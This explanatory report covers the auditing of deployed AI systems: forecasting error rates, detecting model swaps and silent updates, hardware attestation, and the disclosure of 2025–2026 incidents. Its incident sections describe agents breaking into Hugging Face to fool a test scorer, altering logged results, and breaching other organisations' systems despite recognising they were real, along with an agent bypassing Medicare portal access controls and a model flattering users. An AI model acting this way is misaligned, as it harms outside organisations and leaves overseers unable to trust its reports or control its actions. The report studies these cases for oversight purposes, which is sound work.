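Independent researchers do not have access to OpenAI's private conversations with users. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether they could use WildChat instead, a collection of conversations that people shared voluntarily in 2023 and 2024. Using about 100,000 of these conversations and five OpenAI models, they found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. For GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, Williams and colleagues reported an average error of a factor of 2.4 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data.

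Forecasts from WildChat had errors about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents, such as misreporting whether a job is finished, than for the other categories. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations in the sample have no more than two user messages, so they contain little that resembles an agent's work. An outsider could use WildChat to tell a common chat failure from a rare one, but should not rely on it to forecast how an agent that edits files will behave.

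Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from four companies, and compared the result with the ranking from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long conversations designed to bring out serious misconduct such as deception. The 11 models in both rankings came in almost the same order. Sheahan and Carroll do not know whether this is because short everyday chats reveal something about serious misconduct or because Petri's overall score mostly reflects ordinary faults such as invented facts. If the second explanation is right, a regulator who treats that score as a measure of deception is making the mistake that Bean and colleagues warn about.

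Both forecasting studies come from OpenAI and check forecasts only against OpenAI's own traffic. Another developer could repeat them if it kept a random sample of conversations, fixed its forecasts before seeing the outcomes, and used the same procedure to measure forecasts and outcomes. It should also compare its forecasts with the old model's rates, since they might look accurate only because little changed.

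A regulator could benefit from this without seeing the private conversations. The Commission, which can already demand information about general-purpose models, could ask for the forecast rates at release and the measured rates a month later. Over several releases it would learn how large each developer's forecast errors usually are, and could allow for them when a later system card reports that a fault is rare. It would still need someone outside the developer to check a sample of the grader's labels.

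## Whether the tested system is the one in use

OpenAI could check its forecasts because it has the logs of its own traffic. Outsiders have to collect evidence from the product itself. They can scrape it, using a program to copy what a website or app displays. They can open test accounts and record everything the system sends to those accounts, or ask ordinary users to donate their data. They can also send a system the same query repeatedly for months and look for changes in the answers.

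Researchers have used scraping, test accounts and donated data mostly on social media, where a machine-learning system called a recommender chooses the posts each person sees. Large platforms also run research APIs, through which approved researchers can request public posts and their statistics. They do this partly because EU law requires them to share such data. A research API has the same weakness as the bank's separate audit interface, because the company controls it and the public never uses it.

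### TikTok's figures before the 2024 elections

In spring 2024, Philipp Darius and his collaborators collected social media posts by roughly 400 parties around the European Parliament elections. Some numbers from TikTok's research API looked wrong to them, so they compared the API's data with data they scraped from the public site. Darius (2024) reports in *Researcher Data Access Under the DSA* that the API gave far too few views and shares and stopped listing an account's followers after about 3,000. Its like counts were almost right, but its comment counts were the sum of comments and saved videos.

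In *Beyond the margin of error* (Pearson, Silver and colleagues, 2025), two teams with separate access accounts made the same kind of comparison, one for tobacco videos and one for elections. In data from before July 2024, the API's view counts were regularly too low by several orders of magnitude, and some public videos were missing.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, who proved that an auditor with only one source cannot detect whether it is false, cite the TikTok case as a real example of manipulation. The original account doesn't support that. Darius suspected that the API was reading from an outdated or incorrect database, and did not accuse TikTok of intentional manipulation. TikTok's staff had already corrected the like count after researchers complained. They then promised a fix, and by July 2024 the two sources differed only slightly. This fits an error better than a deliberate act,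 although comparing two sources can't rule out intent.

Either way, anyone who had used the API between March and July 2024 to measure how many people saw a party's videos would have got a wrong answer with no warning. Darius advised them to collect their data again.

Other faults appeared after the repair. *PoliTok-DE* (2025), a dataset of political TikTok posts from Germany, reports that in early 2025 the API ignored digits at the end of a search term. A search for "wahl25", a tag for that year's federal election, returned posts with "wahl", the German word for election, and matched about seven times as many posts as intended. The researchers discovered this without a second source because thousands of the posts they received contained none of their search terms.

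### Donated data and test accounts

In *TikTok's Research API*, Entrena-Serrano, Degeling and colleagues (2025) queried the API for about 260,000 videos from data that TikTok users had donated. It returned nothing for 70,239. By scraping, the researchers found that about 36% of the missing videos were no longer public. They also found that when a request for 100 videos included a deleted one, the API could omit some that were still public. They recovered 12,373 videos through new batches and single requests, but at the permitted 1,000 requests a day, testing the last 32,000 twice would have taken about 64 days.

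About one in eight of the donated videos was public but unavailable through the API. Many were advertisements or came from Canadian creators, whom TikTok's documentation excludes. The researchers found no explanation for roughly 15,000 videos. They make no accusation, and say that TikTok had not publicly explained the inconsistencies when they published.

Donated data show what real people saw, but they cover only volunteers and may reach researchers long afterwards. A test account can record each post as the platform delivers it. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, ran one account on Instagram and one on TikTok during election campaigns in 2024 and 2025, and set both to follow political content. In over 200 hours of swiping, the accounts collected more than 4,000 posts. The platforms' research APIs could supply about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the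 Instagram posts.

The Instagram figure mainly reflects a rule that Meta has since relaxed. For much of the study period, Meta gave researchers full data only for accounts with at least 25,000 followers, and about half of the recommended posts came from smaller accounts. The threshold of 100 followers that Meta adopted in November 2025 would exclude only 2.5% of the posts in the same feed.

Bekavac and Mayer also report that TikTok's API supplied only 17% of the data fields that reach a user's browser, and Instagram's only 42%. These percentages are less reliable, since Instagram's comes from a single post and TikTok's matches a comparison that other researchers made in 2023. Some of the missing fields matter to a regulator because their names suggest they record whether the platform had flagged a post or reduced its reach.

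Recording posts on delivery was important because 23% of the TikTok posts, including 46% of the political ones, had disappeared from public view by 4 March 2025. A researcher who scraped the site that day would have missed them. But each account represented a single invented user with a strong interest in politics, so the results cannot show what most people saw.

### A different model under the same name

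Many companies sell access to language models that other companies trained. A customer chooses a model by name and pays for each token, a word or piece of a word. Large models cost more to run, so a provider can save money by serving a smaller one under the same name. It can also serve a quantized copy, with its weights rounded to fewer bits. Rounding from 16 bits to 8 halves the memory they need. In either case, a regulator's test report on the named model doesn't cover the system that some customers are using.

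Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, examined how well a customer could detect such a swap:

| Test | Where it worked | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier trained to recognise each model's style | Different models, about 98% correct; different sizes of one model, about 80% (both from earlier research) | Quantized copies, about 50%, the same as guessing |
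| Asking the model what it is | Name of the model family and its developer | Size and rounding, under 5% correct; a system prompt could also change the stated name |
| Statistical comparison of many answers | Some quantized copies of large models | Smaller models; large models when only a fifth of the answers came from the copy |
| Benchmark scores | Large differences in ability | Quantized copies, which often scored within a point of the original |
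| Exact comparison with the auditor's own copy | Nowhere | Answers to 100 queries never matched exactly, whichever provider supplied them |
| Word probabilities | Most kinds of swap, including rounding | Providers that don't reveal them; models the auditor has no copy of |

The original and quantized models had misleadingly similar benchmark scores. The original 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the quantized copy scored 77.8%. The copy scored higher than the original on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions.

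Honest providers can also fail these tests. Two companies running identical weights on different software or chips will get slightly different probabilities, and one changed word early in an answer can alter the rest. A provider that recognises an audit can also behave differently during it. Cai and colleagues conclude that no test based on software alone is reliable against a determined provider.

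An undetectable swap could still matter because of its effect on rare answers. If a classifier trained on 10,000 examples can't distinguish a quantized copy from the original, most customers won't notice the difference either. But the rounding used in quantization might make a harmful answer that appears once in a million conversations appear once in 10,000, and none of these tests would show it. Cai and colleagues mention effects on safety and bias as a possibility but did not measure them.

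More recent work concentrates on gateways, services that pass a customer's requests on to many different models. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes an audit that examines only the text of the answers. With 80 samples, it flagged a different model 78% of the time, the same model with changed reasoning effort 61% of the time, and the same model with a slightly different temperature (the setting that controls randomness) 8% of the time. The paper treats a change in reasoning effort as an honest adjustment, which the audit should ideally ignore. A regulator might disagree, since reasoning effort made a large difference to GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. The audit also estimates what share of the answers came from another model, which helps to separate the cases. The estimate was 0.53 for a different model and 0.14 for changed reasoning effort. The true share in the first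 case was 1, so the estimate is better for ranking suspected swaps than for measuring their extent.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) takes a similar approach with 16 models from 10 families. It compares each service with a reference fingerprint of the model's usual answers, and covers both services that mix two models and services that replace the model completely.

### Updates without notice

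A provider can also change a model without intending to deceive anyone. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, a 2023 paper by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 on the same questions and reported large differences, including a sharp drop in the ability to recognise prime numbers. Critics then pointed out that every number in that test was prime. The March version had tended to answer yes and the June version no, so the test showed a large change in behaviour but could not show that the model had become worse at mathematics.

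Repeating a whole benchmark every hour to check whether a model has changed is expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper test, which sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely tokens. Fine-tuning usually alters all of a model's weights, so even a prompt unrelated to the change should produce slightly different probabilities.

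The probabilities also vary a little when nothing has changed, because servers process many requests together on different chips. The researchers therefore average several requests from each date. If āᵢ is the earlier average for token i, b̄ᵢ the later one, and n the number of tokens, the difference between the two dates is

S = (1/n) × Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

Suppose two tokens had averages of −0.50 and −1.20 in January and −0.53 and −1.11 in June. Then S = (0.03 + 0.09)/2 = 0.06. To judge whether 0.06 is large, the auditor repeatedly mixes the January and June results, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates S. If only three of 1,000 random splits give 0.06 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation. An auditor who does this hourly needs a strict threshold, because at the usual 5% level an unchanged model would set off about 438 false alarms a year.

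The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning in models of up to 8 billion parameters that the researchers had altered themselves. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for the two other methods they tested. They then monitored 189 real services from ten providers for over four months and found 37 probable changes on 29 of them. All but three of these involved models with public weights, which customers might expect to stay the same wherever they run. Two providers would not give details.

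*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) shows how to detect changes in a model without seeing its token probabilities. Only 23% of the services that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway, reveal any. The researchers look for inputs on which two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place. A model gives each token a score, and if two scores differ by d at temperature T, the odds between the tokens are e^(d/T) to 1. With an exact tie, each token appears half the time. If an update then moves the scores apart by 0.01, the odds at a temperature of 1 become 1.01 to 1, a change too small to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, they become about 22,000 to 1, and one of the two tokens practically disappears.

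To find such inputs, the auditor sends random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that get more than one answer. For most commercial services, this took fewer than 1,500 requests. The researchers tried the method on 131 services from 34 providers, and it cost about a thirtieth as much as earlier methods that use only text.

An alarm from either method means that something in the service has changed, which could be the weights, the system prompt, the software or the chips. It does not show whether the change is for better or worse. Some accidental changes matter. Chauvin and colleagues cite faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 that made Claude's answers worse and at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Nobody identified the faults for weeks, although the company had every log.

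Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can go out of date within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse automatically when any of those conditions is no longer met. Cheap monitoring makes this practical, because an alarm could trigger a short retest of the findings most likely to be affected. A full audit after every alarm would be far too expensive, since some alarms would result only from the provider's purchase of new chips.

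### The same model with other prompts and filters

A system can change without any change to its weights. On three occasions in 2025, the version of the chatbot Grok on the social network X ran with altered system prompts. According to sources that Chauvin and colleagues cite, its developer, xAI, blamed two of the changes on rogue employees and one on a bad update. An auditor monitoring Grok through the developer API would probably have missed the changes, because the altered prompts were in the version on X.

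Neumann and colleagues describe a "prompt stack", in which the model's developer, the company that builds an app on it, and the user each add instructions, without necessarily being able to see all of the others' instructions. They note that companies can change these instructions quickly and often do to fix a newly discovered problem. The company that tested the model may therefore not know what instructions the model runs with today.

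Safeguards create a deliberate difference between the tested system and the public one. A government institute that studies dangerous abilities often wants a version with the safeguards off, because otherwise a refusal could hide an ability. The public gets the version with the safeguards on. Results from both are useful, as evidence of different things:

| What the institute tests | What the result is evidence of | What it cannot show |
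|---|---|---|
| The model without filters or training to refuse | What someone could do with it after removing or bypassing the safeguards, or stealing the weights | How often the public gets harmful help |
| The model without filters, but still trained to refuse | What gets through if the filters fail | The model's full ability, which its refusals may hide |
| The public product, with ordinary requests | How often ordinary users get harmful answers | How the product resists someone who is trying hard |
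| The public product, with skilled attackers | How much effort it takes to bypass the safeguards | What attackers with more time or new methods could do |

A low score with everything switched off is the most widely useful of these results. If the bare model can't help with a biological weapon after a serious attempt to draw out its abilities, the same model behind a filter shouldn't be able to either, unless the product adds a tool, such as search, that supplies the missing knowledge. A low score for the product doesn't show that the bare model is incapable, because refusals may hide a very capable model, in which case the product's safety depends entirely on its safeguards.

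Suppose a model completes 60% of a set of dangerous tasks with its safeguards off, and the filter in the public product blocks 99% of requests for them. Reporting only the 60% exaggerates the current danger to the public, and reporting only the 99% leaves out what would happen if the filter failed. A regulator needs both figures. It also needs the filter's date and version, because the company can replace the filter without changing the model.

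### Fingerprints of the weights

A developer can tie a report to a particular model by publishing a cryptographic hash of the model's weights. The hash is a short string of characters that a standard program computes from the whole weights file, which is about 140 gigabytes for a 70-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits. The same file always produces the same hash, changing even one weight produces a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash.

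If a system card includes the hash of the tested weights, an inspector with access to the company's servers can hash the file in use and compare the two. A match shows that the weights have not changed since the test. Customers can't check this because they never see the file, and a provider could display the right hash while running different weights.

A hash mismatch also gives little indication of how much a model has changed. Rounding the weights, even harmlessly, changes the hash as much as substituting an unrelated model. A hash of the weights alone would not have changed during an incident like Grok's, so a useful fingerprint must also cover the system prompt, filters and software.

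### Attestation from secure hardware

Some processors can vouch for the program they are running. They keep it in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, which even the owner of the machine is not supposed to be able to read or alter. In outline, a customer would check a chatbot like this:

1. The chip's manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each chip and publishes a way to recognise its signatures.
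2. When the server starts, the chip computes a hash of the program it loads, and that program computes a hash of the weights.
3. The customer sends a random number. The chip signs the number together with both hashes, so that the provider can't reuse an old signature.
4. The customer checks the signature and compares the hashes with those in the audit report.
5. The customer encrypts her question so that only the program in the protected area can read it.

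Cai and colleagues measured how much the protection slowed an 8-billion-parameter Llama model running on one Nvidia H100 chip. With a single request at a time, the protection cut output by 15%, from 117 tokens a second to 99. With 64 requests at once, which is closer to commercial use, it cut output by less than 3%, from 971 to 943. The wait for the first token grew by 6 to 11 milliseconds. The largest models run across many chips, and this experiment does not show how much the protection would slow them.

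The same technique can protect the test itself. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Christoph Schnabl and colleagues propose loading the model, the test questions and the scoring program into one protected area, so the developer can keep its weights, and the auditor its questions, hidden from the other. The hardware signs a statement that a model with a given hash got a given score, and customers can later check that the model answering them has the same hash. The researchers built a prototype and tried it with Llama 3.1.

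Customers who rely on attestation must trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider, and researchers have found flaws in secure hardware. Customers also need to know what the signed program does. If its code is secret, a matching hash shows only that it is the same program as last time. The provider could publish the code, or let an auditor read it and confirm the hash. According to Cai and colleagues, the greatest obstacle is that providers have to buy suitable hardware and agree to offer the service.

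Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits of advanced AI. At the highest level, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. They judge that the top two levels are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally, and call for early trials.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip. It is data that lets anyone check that a calculation was correct without seeing the secret numbers in it. In 2024 Tobin South and colleagues used such proofs to verify models' test scores. The developer first publishes a commitment, which works like a hash and fixes the weights without disclosing them. The developer then runs the model on a public set of test questions, and a program turns every step of the calculation into equations and produces a proof that they all hold. Anyone can then check that the committed weights gave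 the stated score.

To link that score to the model in daily use, the provider would also have to prove, for each answer, that the same committed weights produced it. Suppakit Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, also in 2024, extended the idea to training. With their system, the developer commits to both its weights and its training data, and proves that the weights came from training on those data. An auditor can then ask, for example, whether the data included a certain copyrighted work, and get a provable answer without seeing the rest of the data.

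Such proofs are slow to produce because the program has to account for every multiplication, which takes far longer than performing it. Cai and colleagues describe the extra computation for large language models as substantial, and they consider secure hardware the less demanding option. Newer software, such as zkPyTorch (2025), is designed to reduce this work by automatically translating ordinary model code into an efficient proof. The equations usually work with whole numbers, so developers may have to round a model's numbers before they can prove anything about it. The proof then covers the rounded model, and the provider would have to serve that version for the proof to apply. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues add that regulation does not currently provide for such proofs.

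A proof or a signature from a chip can establish that the tested model is the one in use and that nobody invented the score, but it can't fix a bad test. If OpenAI had run SWE-bench Verified on secure hardware, the faulty problems would still have rejected correct solutions, and the hardware would have signed the result. A model that recognises tests would also still recognise them on secure hardware. The choice of questions, the grading and the effort to bring out the model's abilities therefore still need the same scrutiny.

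Proofs are much more practical for the bank than for the chatbot. A logistic regression credit model with 30 inputs needs about 30 multiplications per applicant, while an 8-billion-parameter language model needs roughly 8 billion for every token it generates. The bank could attach a proof to each refusal letter, showing that the audited model calculated the risk from the 30 facts listed in the letter. The applicant would still have to check that the facts were right.

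## Incidents compared with earlier disclosures

When a system fails in public, a regulator can compare what its developer had reported with what happened, and find out which records revealed the fault and how long the developer took to tell anyone. Developers have described four failures from 2025 and 2026 in enough detail for a regulator to do this. In a fifth case, OpenAI held back a model after its own tests.

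### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of why it released the update.

OpenAI's standard tests of the model's behaviour had generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update had seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions. None of the pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour discourage it and staff had discussed the risk for some time.

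The trial met most of the conditions for a useful test. Real users talked to the version that OpenAI planned to release, and the model had no obvious sign that it was being tested. But the trial relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, and people often like being flattered. The update had also added thumbs-up ratings to the training rewards, so the model was likely to score well on them in the trial. OpenAI thinks this addition contributed to the problem.

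By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the fault clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. Outsiders had little earlier documentation to compare with what they saw, because OpenAI publishes system cards for big launches and had considered this update subtle. It admits that its release notes contained too little information. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, called the company's first explanation "relatively thin". OpenAI published a fuller one on 2 May.

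### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had told law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models had done it.

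The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards off to measure the models' full ability. The test environment was supposed to be cut off from the internet. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August states that the agents ran code on Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

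The report also lists earlier warnings. In May, agents that were meant to work separately began leaving each other messages in a shared software store, and some reached the internet. An internal team noticed both around that time. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the store, and the next day responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders closed the weaknesses they had found, and the cyber tests resumed on 7 July, four days before the break-in began.

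Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the report that OpenAI missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later a new alert led OpenAI staff to investigate agents inside the company's systems. They found Hugging Face credentials in the agents' saved files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the intrusion, which connected the two investigations.

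OpenAI has since begun monitoring written reasoning, and says this would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI is judging with hindsight, and staff had already received alerts on 27 June and 5 July. A more important change may be the new rule that staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false. A regulator could ask how often they have paused it.

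### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI also let three outsiders examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on their six days at OpenAI's premises. Two work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

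The investigators' records changed the account of the agents' motives. In July, Fortune (2026) had reported that the agents were looking for test answers and might not have considered this cheating. Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 events from its own records, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), but such records mainly show actions. Wijk and colleagues also had the agents' written reasoning. They concluded that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it, and that they joined the attack despite recognising that it was unethical and outside their task. Written reasoning can be incomplete, but explicit statements like these are hard to reconcile with an innocent mistake.

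The investigation was narrow. OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. None covered how training had produced the behaviour, whether the safeguards worked, or how well OpenAI had responded. According to The Decoder, METR itself had called for outside investigations to trace such behaviour to its causes in training and to assess the developer's remedies. OpenAI's report says the cause was that agents sometimes earned rewards in training for getting round obstacles in unintended ways, and that they did so more often as training went on. Wijk and colleagues did not check this explanation.

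OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also say they worried that a critical report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this worry affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings.

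They could not question the research model, because OpenAI had locked it away after the incident. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the limits of this sample, OpenAI supplied a broader set, for a total of about 1,300. To find out how much was still missing, they picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. Other investigators could use the same check whenever they have two records of the same events.

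Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so AI agents did most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They made several errors, and one described a deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that Sol had lied to them, but could not rule it out. It would have been useful to have another company's model check a sample of the same transcripts.

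### Anthropic's search of old transcripts

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of outside organisations. The six runs made up three incidents, the earliest in April.

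The models were doing exercises that required them to break into a fictional target. Anthropic had told them that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, which ran the test environment. In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. It recognised that the system was real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, after persuading itself that it was in a simulation. The third model, used only for research, stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

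Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The open connection supports this view, but Opus 4.7's behaviour counts against it. Anthropic also suggests that newer models may respond better, but warns that three uncontrolled incidents cannot establish this.

The search began on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day. Anthropic had therefore held the evidence for up to three months. The two organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing. A legal duty to keep logs would have made no difference here without a duty to examine them. Anthropic accepts that it and Irregular could have reviewed the logs more thoroughly.

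### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent was looking for figures on public spending on medicines in an internal test. When the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, blocked its access to some information, the agent found an unauthorised way in. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that OpenAI later told the authorities the agent had read internal program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Australia's deputy prime minister as calling the impact "relatively minor".

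OpenAI discovered the intrusion during a review of old runs that the company started after the Hugging Face incident. Its security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August. OpenAI's technical report on Hugging Face, published two weeks later, does not mention it, although that report was about a different incident.

On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an inbox for security tip-offs from the public. The email came 84 days after the intrusion and at least 29 days after OpenAI had documented what happened. Agency staff saw the message on the afternoon of 11 September and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September, nine days after the email.

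ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI said it had spent the time before giving notice "validating and investigating the facts". Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company should have given notice much sooner, even with partial information. He also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The government is also investigating its own failure to detect the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

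### A release that OpenAI shelved

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The agents in the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents had the same fault, but this time OpenAI found it before customers had the model.

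The news reports do not give a regulator enough to judge how good the tests were. That would require knowing how often the model exceeded its scope and how earlier models did on the same tests. Cancelling a release protects people only from the model that would have been released, and OpenAI had never intended to release the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face.

### Who knew, and when

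| Case | What happened | Developer knew | Affected organisations or authorities knew | Public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Update released 24–25 April 2025 | By 27 April | OpenAI's account mentions no notice to authorities | Users saw it from release; full explanation on 2 May |
| Hugging Face | Break-in, 11–13 July 2026 | Earlier alerts on 27 June and 5 July; link found 20 July | Hugging Face knew of the intrusion by 16 July and OpenAI's role on 20 July | Intrusion on 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
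| Anthropic's tests | Three incidents, the earliest in April 2026 | 23–24 July | Notices sent 27 July; one organisation still not reached by 30 July | 30 July |
| Medicare portal | Unauthorised entry, 18 June 2026 | By 12 August | Email to the agency on 10 September; prime minister's office on 19 September | 24 September |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned October 2026 release shelved | Date of the tests not public | Not public | Press reports on 28 September |

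Anthropic sent the notices three days after it identified the three incidents. OpenAI took at least 29 days after it documented the Medicare intrusion. OpenAI was searching far more data, but it could have sent a short warning while it continued to investigate.

The dates also show how much the discovery of the other breaches depended on one victim, Hugging Face, which noticed its intruder and said so publicly. OpenAI's announcement followed, and the two developers began the searches that uncovered the other breaches only after that. Without Hugging Face's disclosure, Anthropic might not have searched its transcripts that month, and Services Australia might still not know that it had been breached.

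### Logs as evidence

In all three break-ins, the developer's logs contained evidence that the affected organisation either lacked or had overlooked. Logs are most useful when someone searches them with a specific question in mind. OpenAI had recorded messages between the agents since May, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the messages' significance until after the breach.

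Logs can also be incomplete or wrong. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had altered some recorded results in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as small experiments. OpenAI's report, published the same day, states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two reports may describe different data or different kinds of attempt, but a regulator would want the discrepancy explained. The collection of messages may also have been altered, because OpenAI copied it on 20 July from a system over which agents had gained administrator control. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents had changed it much, but could not rule it out.

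Developers should therefore keep logs where the system under test cannot write to them. The victim's records are also valuable because the developer does not control them. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues recommended a second source for the same reason, and in the Hugging Face incident, the second source showed who was responsible.

Reading the logs is expensive. According to Information Age, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to examine about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents. Few regulators could repeat that work. They could more realistically check a random sample and test whether the developer's search finds incidents the regulators already know about.

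### What incidents can establish

One well-documented incident is enough to prove that a kind of failure can happen. The July 2026 incident showed that a model can attack an outside company without a malicious user.

Incidents are much weaker evidence of how common such failures are. Anthropic's figures work out to one affected run in about 23,500, but this is not the rate at which Claude breaks into real systems, because the exercises told the models to attack something and the usual safeguards were off. Anthropic also does not say how many incidents its search might have missed. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, which shows that the problem extends well beyond the famous cases but does not give a rate per run. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler adds that two companies' disclosures within nine days do not establish a pattern across the industry.

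The unknown incidents may also differ in kind from the known ones. OpenAI improved its search for the types of behaviour seen in the Hugging Face case, so it will probably find more cases like that one than other kinds. A victim is more likely to notice a crashed server than a copied file. And when testing works, as it apparently did with GPT-6.1 Astra, there may be no incident to count. A list of incidents therefore understates how well testing works, and because it omits undetected failures, it also overstates how safe the systems are.

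### What the earlier reports had warned of

Some of the warnings were right. A month after METR reported how often GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, agents running on Sol joined an attack meant to cheat on a test. But only about 5% of the agents ran on Sol. The rest ran on an unreleased research model that no public report covered, and the summaries of internal risks that SB 53 requires go only to the state.

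Developers had also been right to test for hacking ability. The agents at Hugging Face found and used previously unknown flaws. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 included tests of that ability, yet Anthropic's models broke into real companies with basic methods such as guessing weak passwords. A regulator who focused on the most advanced skill in the system card could have overlooked what a model might do with ordinary skills and an open internet connection.

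The larger gap was in the situations the tests covered. In 2025, the tests that could block an OpenAI release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. But GPT-4o flattered people who had asked for ordinary help, and the agent in the Medicare portal was looking up public spending. The Medicare case is an example of the unforeseen routes to harm that Barnett and Thiergart had warned about.

The test can also push a model towards misconduct. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. An agent given a task it could not complete honestly had a strong reason to look for another way to pass.

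OpenAI says that in preliminary experiments, the instructions and software used in its public coding product cut the models' tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1% of the level in its research tests. If that holds up, the incident is poor evidence of what customers would experience, but it still directly shows the danger of running such tests, because a model that no customer could use harmed Hugging Face.

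## Audit laws and outside assessments in practice

After the break-ins of 2026, the largest AI developers promised to let outsiders assess them. By then, employers in New York City and the biggest online platforms in Europe had faced compulsory audits for about two years or more, and researchers had begun to check how well those audits worked.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or ranks people for a job or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since July 2023, with fines that start at $500 (*Designing for Ethical AI*, 2026).

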